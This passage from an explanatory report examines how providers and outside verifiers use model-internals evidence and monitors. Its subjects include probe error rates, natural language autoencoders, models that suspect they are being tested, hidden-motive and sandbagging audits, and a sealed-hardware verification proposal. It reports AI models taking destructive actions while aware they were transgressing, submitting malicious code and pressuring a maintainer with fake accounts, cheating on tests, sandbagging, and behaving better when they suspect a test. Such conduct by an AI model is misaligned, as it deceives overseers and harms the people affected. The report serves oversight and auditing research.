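| 1 in 1,000 | 930 | 70 | 54,945 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 93 | 7 | 54,995 | 0.17% |

The monitor is still useful for deciding which sessions to review. A flag raises the chance that a session is malicious from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 60, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 1 in 13,500. But a flag is a poor basis for cutting customers off automatically, since about 59 harmless users would lose access for each attacker.

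Reward hacking differs greatly because it was so common in Goodfire's tests. If half of all attempts involved cheating, 94 per cent of the flags from a probe with the same two error rates would be correct. A company training an agent could therefore act on a flag much more readily than a business screening the public for hackers.

Lowering the false-flag rate helps more than raising the catch rate. The kettle firm originally wanted to claim that its detector caught at least 95 per cent of tricks and flagged at most one honest customer in a thousand. With 1 attack in 1,000, about half the flags from a detector that just met that standard would be correct. Goodfire's false-flag rate on harmless sessions is 55 times the firm's limit. A stricter threshold would lower that rate but miss more attacks, so a customer needs to see the error rates at several thresholds before choosing one.

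### What a second review has to achieve

A person or another model has to separate the 930 real attacks from the 54,945 false flags. Suppose this second reviewer confirms 95 per cent of the real attacks, or 884. For at least half of the cases it confirms to be real attacks, it can wrongly confirm no more than 884 harmless sessions, or 1.6 per cent of the false flags. For at least nine out of ten to be real, the limit is 98 sessions, or 0.18 per cent.

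That is hard because the probe has already removed the easy cases. The harmless sessions that remain are those that most resemble attacks, such as an engineer testing a company's own defences. In Google's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 6.7 per cent of the harmless security questions and missed 16 per cent of short attacks. A reviewer with those error rates would confirm 781 attacks and 3,687 harmless sessions, so about 17 per cent of the confirmed cases would be real attacks. Today's models should do better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they would have to do much better to cut the share of harmless sessions flagged to 0.18 per cent.

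The reviewer also needs evidence the probe didn't have. If both respond to mentions of passwords and break-ins, the reviewer will tend to repeat the probe's mistakes. It might instead check whether the user owns the system under attack, or what the agent's tools did. No reviewer can recover the 70 attacks that the probe never flagged, and the whole system catches at most 884 of 1,000 attacks.

Running both stages is still cheap. If every session is a single exchange, the probe costs $185 per million sessions. Sending the 55,875 flagged sessions to the monitor that costs $5,420 per million adds about $303, and sending them to the $200,000 one adds about $11,175. A business could therefore afford the most expensive monitor for flagged sessions even if it couldn't afford it for all of them. Human reviewers who spent three minutes on each flagged session would need about 2,800 hours.

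For the kettle firm, having staff review flagged messages could save more than it cost. Suppose a fraud monitor had the same error rates, the agent handled 50,000 messages a month, and 50 of them were attempts at a £500 fraud. The monitor would raise about 2,794 flags, including 46 or 47 of the frauds. At £2 per review, checking them all would cost about £5,600 and could prevent losses of about £23,000, if staff recognised the frauds. If the firm instead refused every flagged request automatically, it would deny refunds to about 2,750 honest customers.

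Goodfire measured those error rates on malicious hacking, though, so the firm shouldn't expect them to hold for invented stories about kettles and would have to measure the error rates for those itself.

### Testing a monitor from outside

The firm can learn how many of a month's live flags were false by having staff investigate each one. It can hardly learn how many frauds the monitor missed, because at the rates above, staff would have to read about 13,500 unflagged sessions to find one.

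The practical alternative is for the firm to send known cases through the service and count the flags, as with the provider's detector in the opening example. If staff wrote about 280 attempts to trick the agent, the firm could measure a catch rate of 93 per cent to within three percentage points. It would need about 2,000 honest conversations to measure a false-flag rate of 5.5 per cent to within one point.

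Stricter claims need larger tests. To be 95 per cent confident that the monitor flags fewer than one honest customer in a thousand, the firm would need about 3,000 honest conversations without a false flag. It should repeat the test whenever the host changes the model. Even a good result covers only the kinds of trick that the staff thought of. Attackers can also optimise their inputs against a probe, and Kramár and colleagues found that their designs did little to prevent this.

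A Baseten customer that receives the monitor's flags can run all these tests without the weights. Testing Google's probes is harder for a business building on Gemini. It could send harmful prompts and count the refusals, but a refusal might come from the model's training, a probe or another filter. Unless Google reveals which safeguard acted, the business can measure only their combined effect and not the probes' own error rate, however well the probes may be protecting its users.

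## A developer reports on its own model's internals: Anthropic's audits and system cards

If the kettle firm's agent runs on Claude, nobody is better placed to study the model's internals than Anthropic, which trains and sells it. Anthropic tests new models for dangerous behaviour before release. In its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, researchers also used a tool that describes a model's activations in plain English. The firm can read what Anthropic publishes about such audits but cannot repeat them.

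### Turning activations into text

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post from May, explains how the tool works. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a list of features, which a trained researcher then has to interpret. A natural language autoencoder rewrites them as a passage of text. To build one, researchers make three copies of the same language model:

- The target model stays unchanged and supplies the activations.
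- The verbalizer takes the activations from one point in a text and writes an explanation of them.
- The reconstructor reads only that explanation and tries to rebuild the activations.

Suppose the target model has just read a message about a cracked kettle, and its activations are h = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5). The verbalizer writes "a customer wants a refund", and from those words the reconstructor produces ĥ = (1.5, −0.2, 0.1). One way to measure the error is the squared distance between the two lists:

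‖h − ĥ‖² = 0.5² + 0.8² + 0.4² = 1.05.

If the verbalizer had written "a customer wants a refund, and the story sounds rehearsed", the reconstructor might have produced (1.8, −0.7, 0.5), with an error of 0.13. The second explanation scores better because it contains more of the information in h.

Anthropic trains the verbalizer and the reconstructor together on a large collection of activations, using reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for explanations that lead to good reconstructions. The explanations are uninformative and the reconstructions inaccurate at first, but both improve with training. When Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, for example, the explanations mentioned "rabbit" as the planned rhyme before the model had written it.

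### Why a good reconstruction does not make the text true

The training score compares two lists of numbers. Nobody has a correct description of the model's actual reasoning, so the score doesn't measure whether the explanation matches that reasoning.

In principle, the verbalizer and the reconstructor could therefore develop a private code. If the verbalizer wrote "a sunny day" for every suspicious message and the reconstructor learned what that meant, the error would be low even though the explanation was false. Both start as copies of a model already trained on English, which makes them more likely to use words in their ordinary senses, but the reconstruction score alone does not ensure that they do.

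Small false details are a more likely problem. Suppose the verbalizer falsely adds that the customer is writing from Leeds, and the reconstruction shifts to (1.8, −0.7, 0.6). The error rises from 0.13 to 0.14, so training barely discourages the addition. Anthropic gives a real example in which an explanation attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it.

The verbalizer's description may also include judgments that the target model did not make. The verbalizer is a capable language model, and it can infer a good deal from the activations about the text the target model was reading. If that text is an implausible story, the verbalizer might describe it as implausible even if the target model had not registered this. Even a correct description of what the activations contain does not show that the target model used that information, as Barez and colleagues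 warned about all methods of this kind.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, the paper behind the post, describes the explanations as "plausible interpretations" that become more informative during training. This is a weaker claim than saying they are faithful.

An invented motive in an explanation is much harder to catch than an invented detail such as a jacket, which anyone with the transcript can check. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across explanations instead of relying on single statements, and tries to confirm findings by independent methods before fully trusting them.

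Some explanations are easy to confirm. If one describes a rhyme the model is planning, the model's next line will show whether it used that rhyme. In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the explanations helped researchers find the training data responsible. Researchers can inspect that data directly, so the finding does not depend on the explanations being accurate.

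### Signs that a model suspects a test

The best-known result concerns safety tests. In one simulation, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and learns something it could use to blackmail the engineer. A refusal to blackmail is reassuring only if Claude would also refuse in a real situation.

Recent Claude models sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic examined cases where they did not write this, and found explanations such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". It then looked for similar signs elsewhere.

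| Material | Explanations with signs that the model suspects a test |
|---|---|
| A test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding | 16% of the time |
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% of problems |
| Real claude.ai conversations, from users who let Anthropic train on them | Under 1% |

In the test of destructive actions, Claude never openly stated the suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic does not say which independent methods, if any, confirmed this particular result. The post's main support for it is the table's contrast between tests and real conversations. If the tool simply tended to write about tests, it should have done so for real conversations too.

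That comparison would be stronger if the real conversations resembled the tests. Benchmark problems have a distinctive format, and the verbalizer could have been responding to that format rather than to any suspicion in the model. Running it on real coding work of the same type would show how often it wrongly reports suspicion. Researchers could also remove the supposed suspicion from the model's activations and see whether the model then behaves worse, which would test both whether the suspicion exists and whether it affects behaviour.

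If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, test results overstate how well it behaves in use. Suppose a refund agent resists 99 per cent of tricks when it suspects a test and 90 per cent otherwise. If it suspects a test 26 per cent of the time, its measured success rate is 0.26 × 99 + 0.74 × 90 = 92.3 per cent. It almost never suspects real customers of testing it, so its success rate with them is about 90 per cent, which means roughly 10 failures in every 100 tricks instead of the 8 measured in testing.

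The kettle firm's own tests could have the same weakness, because tricks that staff invent quickly may look more artificial than anything a customer writes. The firm can reduce the risk by building its tests from past conversations, with the real order data attached.

### Searching for a hidden motive

Anthropic also measured whether the explanations help an auditor find something it did not already know about. Researchers trained a version of an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, to have a single hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. An auditor then investigated the habits and succeeded by identifying the motivation.

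In earlier rounds of this exercise, interpretability tools helped mainly because the auditor could use them to find the training data that caused the behaviour. This time the auditor had no access to that data. It succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with natural language autoencoders, and less than 3 per cent of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

This is a clear improvement, and it still leaves the auditor failing at least 85 times in 100. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that there is nothing to find. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden motive. If an audit would find such a motive 15 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability only to

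(0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) = 8.6 per cent.

Twenty independent searches would find the motive 96 per cent of the time, but repeated searches with one tool are likely to miss the same things. Anthropic calls the exercise a toy model and interprets the results cautiously.

Compute also limits the searches. The verbalizer generates hundreds of tokens for every token it explains. At 300 tokens each, explaining every token of a 2,000-token refund conversation would take 600,000 tokens. Anthropic considers the method impractical for whole transcripts or for large-scale monitoring during training, so its researchers must choose where to look.

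### Internal evidence in the documents customers read

Customers mostly learn of findings about a model's internals from its system card, which the developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and known problems. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports, which cover its models and safeguards more broadly. Both kinds of document mix claims about internals with other claims.

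| Claim | Where Anthropic makes it | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 is aware that some of its destructive actions are transgressive | System card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Interpretability analyses, which "indicate" it |
| Fable 5 is about as well aligned as Mythos 5 | Announcement of the two models | An assessment of Mythos 5, and the statement that both are the same underlying model |
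| Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning | System card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Performance on problems, which needs no access to activations to measure |
| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings is low | Risk report of August 2026 | An overall judgement |

The claim in the top row depends most heavily on internal evidence. Anthropic reports in the card that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goal, and that the model is aware at the time that it is transgressing. The summary of the card qualifies this claim only with the word "indicate", without an error rate or probability.

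*Section 4a*, a third-party summary of the earlier card for Mythos Preview, describes similar evidence in more detail. Representations of rule-breaking and concealment were active while the model broke rules, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of either. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, this is evidence of an association. It does not establish that the model acted because of those representations, and describing the model as "aware" on this evidence is a strong claim.

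The same problem arose with Goodfire's direction for reward hacking, which responded to cheating as a topic. A model that reads an instruction not to delete files and then deletes them may represent rule-breaking simply because the rule is in its context. Even so, the finding would still matter to a deployer, because the model had the rule available and broke it anyway.

The second row matters as much to a buyer of Fable 5, because Anthropic ran its automated alignment assessment on Mythos 5 and expects Fable 5 to behave similarly. That is a reasonable inference if the underlying model is the same, but the buyer has only Anthropic's word that it is. Later versions raise a similar problem. A natural language autoencoder learns from one model's activations, so Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6 do not automatically carry over to Fable 5.2.

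The most useful result in the Fable 5 card for a firm worried about manipulation is a benchmark score, not a finding about internals. Mythos 5 had the best score yet on a prompt injection benchmark built by Gray Swan, an outside security company. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent reads. The benchmark covers only part of the kettle firm's problem, because a customer who lies about a crack is giving the agent false information, not planted instructions.

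According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August risk report raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment to "low", from "very low" in February. That rating covers only catastrophic harm, so an agent could wrongly refuse a tenth of all refunds without affecting it.

### What the public versions leave out

Anthropic removed some passages from its public report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage work. Anthropic says it removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. Its technical employees, including an internal team that stress-tests such reports, could read the full version, and the company planned to show the removed passages to some outside reviewers.

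One such reviewer is METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of the February 2026 risk report, METR read a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages missing from the public version of the report. It also received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark where its conclusions depend on evidence the public cannot see, so that readers know which ones they have to take on trust.

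The arrangement has limits. In November 2026, METR published a longer assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR also concluded that the August risk report had understated this speedup.

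These reviews concern the pace of research, not the meaning of activations. They still affect how much readers should trust the documents as a whole, because an outside reviewer who saw more than the public did found one of Anthropic's conclusions too mild.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had changed direction over the previous year (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Its main aim had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts work together. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially detecting misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

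One reason is that written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable guide to what models do. Lindsey cites the finding that Mythos 5.2 can solve more without writing its reasoning down. People can learn less from a model's text when it does more of its reasoning silently. Lindsey also cites a report from OpenAI that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Lindsey's other main reason is to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on people and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and which parts of its situation led to its decision. Lindsey also wants the public to be able to understand the answers.

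*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change. Two of the leading groups have therefore turned away from the research most likely to produce a complete account of a model. Deployers should expect tools that detect specific kinds of problems, rather than wait for a full explanation of how their agents decide.

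The change also makes deployers more dependent on providers. The kettle firm can read what its agent writes, including any reasoning that the interface returns. If that text becomes less informative with each new model, more of the useful evidence will be in activations that only the provider can examine.

### The seller's conflict of interest

Anthropic decides which models to examine, which transcripts to explain, when to stop looking and what to publish. It also profits when customers trust the results. Readers can see where a report has been redacted, but they cannot see whether Anthropic skipped an analysis or left out a finding.

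Even an accurate figure can mislead if readers don't know how the company selected the cases. After Anthropic disclosed three security incidents involving its models, Representative Greg Casar demanded more information. In a follow-up letter, his office complained that the company had not fully answered which models, periods and types of evaluation its review of 141,006 runs covered, or whether it could affirm that there were no other incidents. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. That rate would be reassuring if the runs were typical of risky use, but it would mean almost nothing if most of them gave the model no chance to do harm.

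In Anthropic's defence, only it could have produced this evidence, since outsiders do not have Claude's weights. It has also published findings that hurt it. The results on whether Claude suspects it is being tested cast doubt on Anthropic's own safety tests, and the claim that Mythos 5 knows when it is transgressing is bad publicity. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own analysis of the incident.

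The August risk report also disclosed that, for eleven months, the filters meant to stop Claude helping with biological weapons had not covered chats with contractors, a lapse The Next Web highlighted. In a commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, praised the company for revealing alarming facts that it did not have to disclose. But this praise depends on the presumption that Anthropic is "not silently omitting the worst of it", which an outsider cannot check.

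Deployers can take seriously the findings that Anthropic has published against its own interest, even without being able to verify them, because a seller has little reason to falsely report that its model knowingly breaks rules. These disclosures lend much less support to Anthropic's reassuring findings, and they are almost no evidence that the model lacks faults Anthropic has not reported. A company that sells itself as responsible also gains something from disclosing some faults.

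The seller's evidence is the only evidence because only the seller has access, but that doesn't make it reliable. Providers could give others access, as OpenAI has begun to do.

### Goodfire's work inside OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements for staff from four outside organisations, including Goodfire, to work inside the company as "embedded assessors". According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire's researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor training runs, debug them and improve alignment. Their primary audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

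Another of the four, Apollo Research, has a task closer to an audit. It will send six people for four months to assess four claims, one of which is that OpenAI's training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo may also explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers will be able to judge how much to discount the reports.

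Critics think the whole programme falls short. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Von Arx thinks conversations matter because employees can tell assessors what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

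Goodfire's financial ties complicate its position further. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying the company. Altman spoke with Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how their AI had caused security breaches. According to Mowshowitz's account of the report, Goodfire declined because it thought it could do more good on its own. Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, is also an investor in Goodfire. OpenAI's protocols for assessors include rules on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, but disclosing a conflict does not remove it.

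The work may well make OpenAI's models safer. If Goodfire finds that training has taught a model to close complaints without solving them, and OpenAI corrects this, the kettle firm benefits even if it never reads a report. But if the finding stays inside OpenAI, the firm cannot cite it when it has to justify relying on the model.

### What the kettle firm can infer

The published warnings are most useful to the firm for showing what it should guard against. If a model can take a forbidden action while representing it as forbidden, a system prompt instruction never to refund more than £100 is weak protection, so the refund tool itself should reject larger amounts. If written reasoning is becoming less informative, the firm's logs should record every tool call and the order data behind it, as well as the agent's stated reason.

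The firm cannot turn Anthropic's figures into error rates for its own shop. A 16 per cent rate of suspicion in a coding test does not measure how many customers will fool the agent with a false story. If a system card mentions no problem with refunds, that may only be because nobody tested them.

A natural language autoencoder also would not settle the complaint of the customer who thinks the agent took her for a fraudster. If Anthropic ran the tool on her conversation, the explanation might include "the customer seems dishonest". But Anthropic does not fully trust a single statement of this kind about the model's reasoning without other evidence, so the firm should not repeat it to her as the reason for the refusal.

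When a provider uses evidence about a model's internals to help sell it, the firm can ask which model version the researchers examined, how they chose the transcripts, how often the method raises false alarms on ordinary business conversations, and what second method gave the same result. The firm would learn more for its decision about the £500 limit from a trial in which the agent recommends refunds between £100 and £500 and staff check each one before paying.

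## An independent check of internal evidence in a sealed environment: the Lexsi Labs proposal

Anthropic chooses what to publish about Claude's internals, and OpenAI chooses which outsiders may study its models. In May 2026, Seth and Sankarapu proposed an arrangement that would give providers less control. The provider would make a claim about its model and back it with evidence from the model's internals. An outside verifier would reproduce that evidence on the real weights, inside sealed hardware that keeps them secret, and publish the outcome whether or not it suited the provider.

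Both authors work for Lexsi Labs, a company, and may have a commercial interest in demand for such checks. Their position paper specifies a pilot but reports no results from one.

### What passing a test cannot rule out

Suppose a provider says that its model has no hidden objective. A model that has one but behaves well during tests will produce the same results as a model that has none. If a buyer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of a hidden objective, and both kinds of model would pass every test, the buyer should still think the chance is 5 per cent after a thousand passes.

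The argument is weaker against a model that hides its objective imperfectly. If such a model reveals it in one test out of a thousand, 3,000 independent tests have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. But the buyer would have to know this rate, which can't be determined from the test results alone.

Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests for many other claims, including what a model can do, how biased it is and how well it handles specified inputs. The kettle firm's claim that its agent resists 95 per cent of a given set of tricks is of this kind. They consider internal evidence necessary, though not yet sufficient, to show that a model is free of deception or hidden objectives.

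### What 21 governance instruments presume

Seth and Sankarapu argue that governments increasingly ask for this harder kind of claim. They compared 21 laws, guidelines and company frameworks with the access that outside evaluators, such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute, routinely get. They call the shortfall the audit gap.

| Rating | What it means | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green and amber | Outsiders can check some claims now, and others only in part | 1 | Singapore's AI Verify |
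| Amber | Outsiders could check the claims in part, with special access | 16 | Article 55 of the EU AI Act, on the most capable general-purpose models |
| Red | The claims presume access that outsiders do not have | 3 | Articles 14, 16 and 43 of the EU AI Act; California's SB-53; its vetoed predecessor, SB-1047 |
| No rating | | 1 | A United Nations resolution |

The clearest example of the problem is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires that human overseers be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output but sets no standard for how faithful an explanation must be. On a lenient reading, a provider could comply by supplying heatmaps, even though these did little to help the clinicians in the Michigan experiment recognise a biased model.

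The ratings depend heavily on judgement. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 rows against the primary legal texts. SB-53 and Article 55 have the same entry for access (behavioural tests plus documents), but SB-53 is rated red and Article 55 amber. They justify the red rating by saying that this evidence cannot establish what SB-53 requires developers to assess, which is a gap between claim and evidence more than a gap in access. They also concede that some lawmakers may have deliberately required companies to follow a process instead of proving a property.

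### The six elements of the pilot

1. The claim must be decidable. It takes the form "the model reliably does X in context C", and the verifier must be able to test it on prompts that the verifier controls. The example in the paper is refusing to give detailed help with making biological weapons.
2. The provider supplies ordinary refusal rates and three lines of internal evidence.
3. The verifier, or another independent body, sets minimum thresholds before the work starts. The provider and verifier may agree on stricter ones but not on looser ones.
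4. The verifier reproduces the evidence inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that runs agreed code on secret data and can attest to what it ran. The verifier uses the provider's published code and logs any departure from it.
5. Both sides agree on a computing budget in advance, such as one day on an H100, a processor widely used for AI. This stops the verifier from searching endlessly for a failure and the provider from running up the cost.
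6. The verifier publishes a report that says whether it reproduced the evidence fully, partly or not at all.

The three lines of evidence have separate thresholds.

| Evidence | What the provider must show | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The activations reveal whether a prompt calls for a refusal | AUROC of 0.95 |
| Activation patching | Disabling certain components makes the model refuse less often | A drop of 1.5 standard deviations |
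| Comparison before and after training | The probe's direction, or the set of components, emerged during safety training | Any positive difference |

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a fraud probe gives four fraudulent messages scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and five honest ones 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Of the 20 possible pairs of a fraudulent and an honest message, the fraudulent message scores higher in 19, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 19/20, or 0.95. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

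AUROC measures how well a probe ranks messages, but a firm also has to choose a threshold. In this example, a threshold of 0.65 catches three of the four frauds and flags no honest customers, while 0.35 catches all four and flags one honest customer in five. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 catches half the frauds when it flags 1 per cent of honest customers, and 22 per cent when it flags one in a thousand. The kettle firm wanted to catch 95 per cent at that lower rate, which would require an AUROC of about 0.9996.

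The other two thresholds are also fairly easy to meet. Suppose a model refuses 96 per cent of dangerous prompts on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points across test sets. Disabling the components would then only have to lower the rate to 93 per cent. This drop would show that the components contribute to refusals, but the model would still refuse nearly as often without them. Seth and Sankarapu also want the refusal rate to fall below a set level, but don't specify it. For the comparison before and after training, a rise in the probe's AUROC from 0.950 to 0.951 would count as a positive difference.

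### Size limits and a mismatch with the argument

Seth and Sankarapu think that a verifier could already run probes and small-scale patching in sealed hardware on models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They concede that full patching is not yet feasible on models with 405 billion or more. The comparison before and after training is also not yet feasible when it requires the base model, the version from before safety training, which providers have competitive reasons to withhold. For now, the pilot could therefore deliver two of its three lines of evidence, on medium-sized models. Kimi K3, the open model that Goodfire monitors on Baseten, is more than 40 times as large as a model with 70 billion parameters.

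Lexsi Labs' goal for 2028 is for providers to be able to include a certificate from a 72-hour audit in their Article 55 filings. The certificate would list the probe's AUROC, the patching result and a code identifying the sealed environment.

The case for internal evidence rests on showing that a model has no hidden objectives, but the pilot's worked example concerns something the model reliably does, which a verifier can largely test from outside. A claim of absence is hard to test in the same way, because training a probe to detect a hidden objective takes labelled examples of that objective, and nobody has examples of one they don't know about. Researchers can plant an objective in a copy of the model and train the probe on that, but planted objectives may be unusually easy to find.

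### Whether internal access helps auditors

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* compares black-box auditing to crash-testing a car, and auditing with access to the weights to crash-testing the car and also inspecting every component. An ideal auditor could only gain from the extra information, but real auditors have limited time and imperfect tools, so experiments are needed to find out whether they benefit.

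Seth and Sankarapu rely mainly on the first round of Anthropic's hidden-motive exercise, held in 2025 with four teams of human auditors. Three of the teams discovered the model's secret aim, which was to exploit flaws in the scoring used to train it. Seth and Sankarapu contrast teams that had interpretability tools with a team that had no access to the training data, so their comparison cannot separate the value of the tools from the value of the data.

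In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described AI agents attempting the same exercise. A single agent succeeded 13 per cent of the time, and a system that pooled many agents' findings succeeded 42 per cent of the time. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to success. In one run, an interpretability tool suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by questioning the model. Anthropic had used the exercise while developing the agents, so these rates may not hold elsewhere.

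### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *AuditBench*. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained each into four versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Two versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from documents describing it. One version in each pair was trained more strongly not to confess the behaviour.

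An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. It could submit ten guesses, and one correct guess was enough to succeed.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Needs the model's internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Many conversations in which the model writes the user's message | No | 53.2% |
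| Many replies whose first words the tool has already written | No | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not use the model's internals. In each, a second AI model wrote a varied batch of prompts for the investigator. The same techniques gave no improvement over ordinary chat when the investigator had to write its own prompts.

The effect of the five internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target. On models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. These figures come from a rerun after Sheshadri and colleagues corrected an error in the data for the stronger training.

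Internal tools did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 with features from a sparse autoencoder. Even here, two of the prompting tools did better, with 15.

Investigators also failed to use good evidence. One target cheated on impossible coding problems by writing programs that returned the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and never tested for that kind of cheating. A more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5 might have made the connection.

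Seth and Sankarapu cite *AuditBench* as evidence that narrow internal checks are already workable. *AuditBench* partly supports this claim, but it also shows that a tool can work on easy targets and do harm on harder ones. They also cite *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), which describes an audit that did not rely on activations. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts for each of five models, and a human auditor read the most suspicious ones. The auditor identified all three saboteurs within two hours, but Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide.

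*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that deliberately underperformed on tests, mixed in with harmless ones. The auditors misjudged most of them. Probes gave a useful signal but also raised false alarms about harmless models with odd habits. A verifier in the Lexsi pilot could guard against these false alarms by including harmless models of this kind in the test.

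### Checking a claim that someone has already made

The Lexsi verifier starts from a stated claim, so its task should be easier than that of an investigator in *AuditBench*, who has to guess what is wrong with a model. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested a task closer to the verifier's, using behaviour that nobody had planted.

In one case the researchers studied, 26 of 30 responses from the open model Gemma 3 27B misstated which numbers a short piece of code could produce. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had caused the error.

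The researchers then showed Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Opus could also consult a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of these tools made its predictions more accurate. Their outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but almost never linked them. The natural language autoencoder stated the causal link for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour. Barez and colleagues cite this result and say that making such tools useful to AI auditors is an open challenge.

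Karvonen and colleagues suggest why the same tools had done better in earlier exercises. A planted behaviour often shows up in the activations as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, so it stands out. The cause of a natural mistake is usually in the prompt itself, so nothing looks out of place. This is a reason to doubt that success on planted objectives would carry over to real ones.

However, the tools in this study could only read activations. The researchers excluded methods that change activations, because using them would come close to running the experiment whose result Opus had to predict. The study therefore does not count against the pilot's patching evidence.

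Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, found a modest benefit from methods that measure what influences a model's output. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, such as whether to buy a car given its price and colour. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. When the models gave no explanations, the agent was right 75.0 per cent of the time from the decisions alone and 79.7 per cent with the best gradient-based method. Sparse autoencoders and the other internal tools gave no reliable benefit. When the researchers had trained the models to explain their rules accurately, the agent was right 81.8 per cent of the time by asking for the explanation, more often than with any internal tool.

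These results favour the patching line over the probe line, because patching also measures influence on the output. They also suggest that a verifier should always report how well it could have done without the internals. The pilot calls for refusal rates alongside the internal evidence but does not require that comparison.

### Objections and replies

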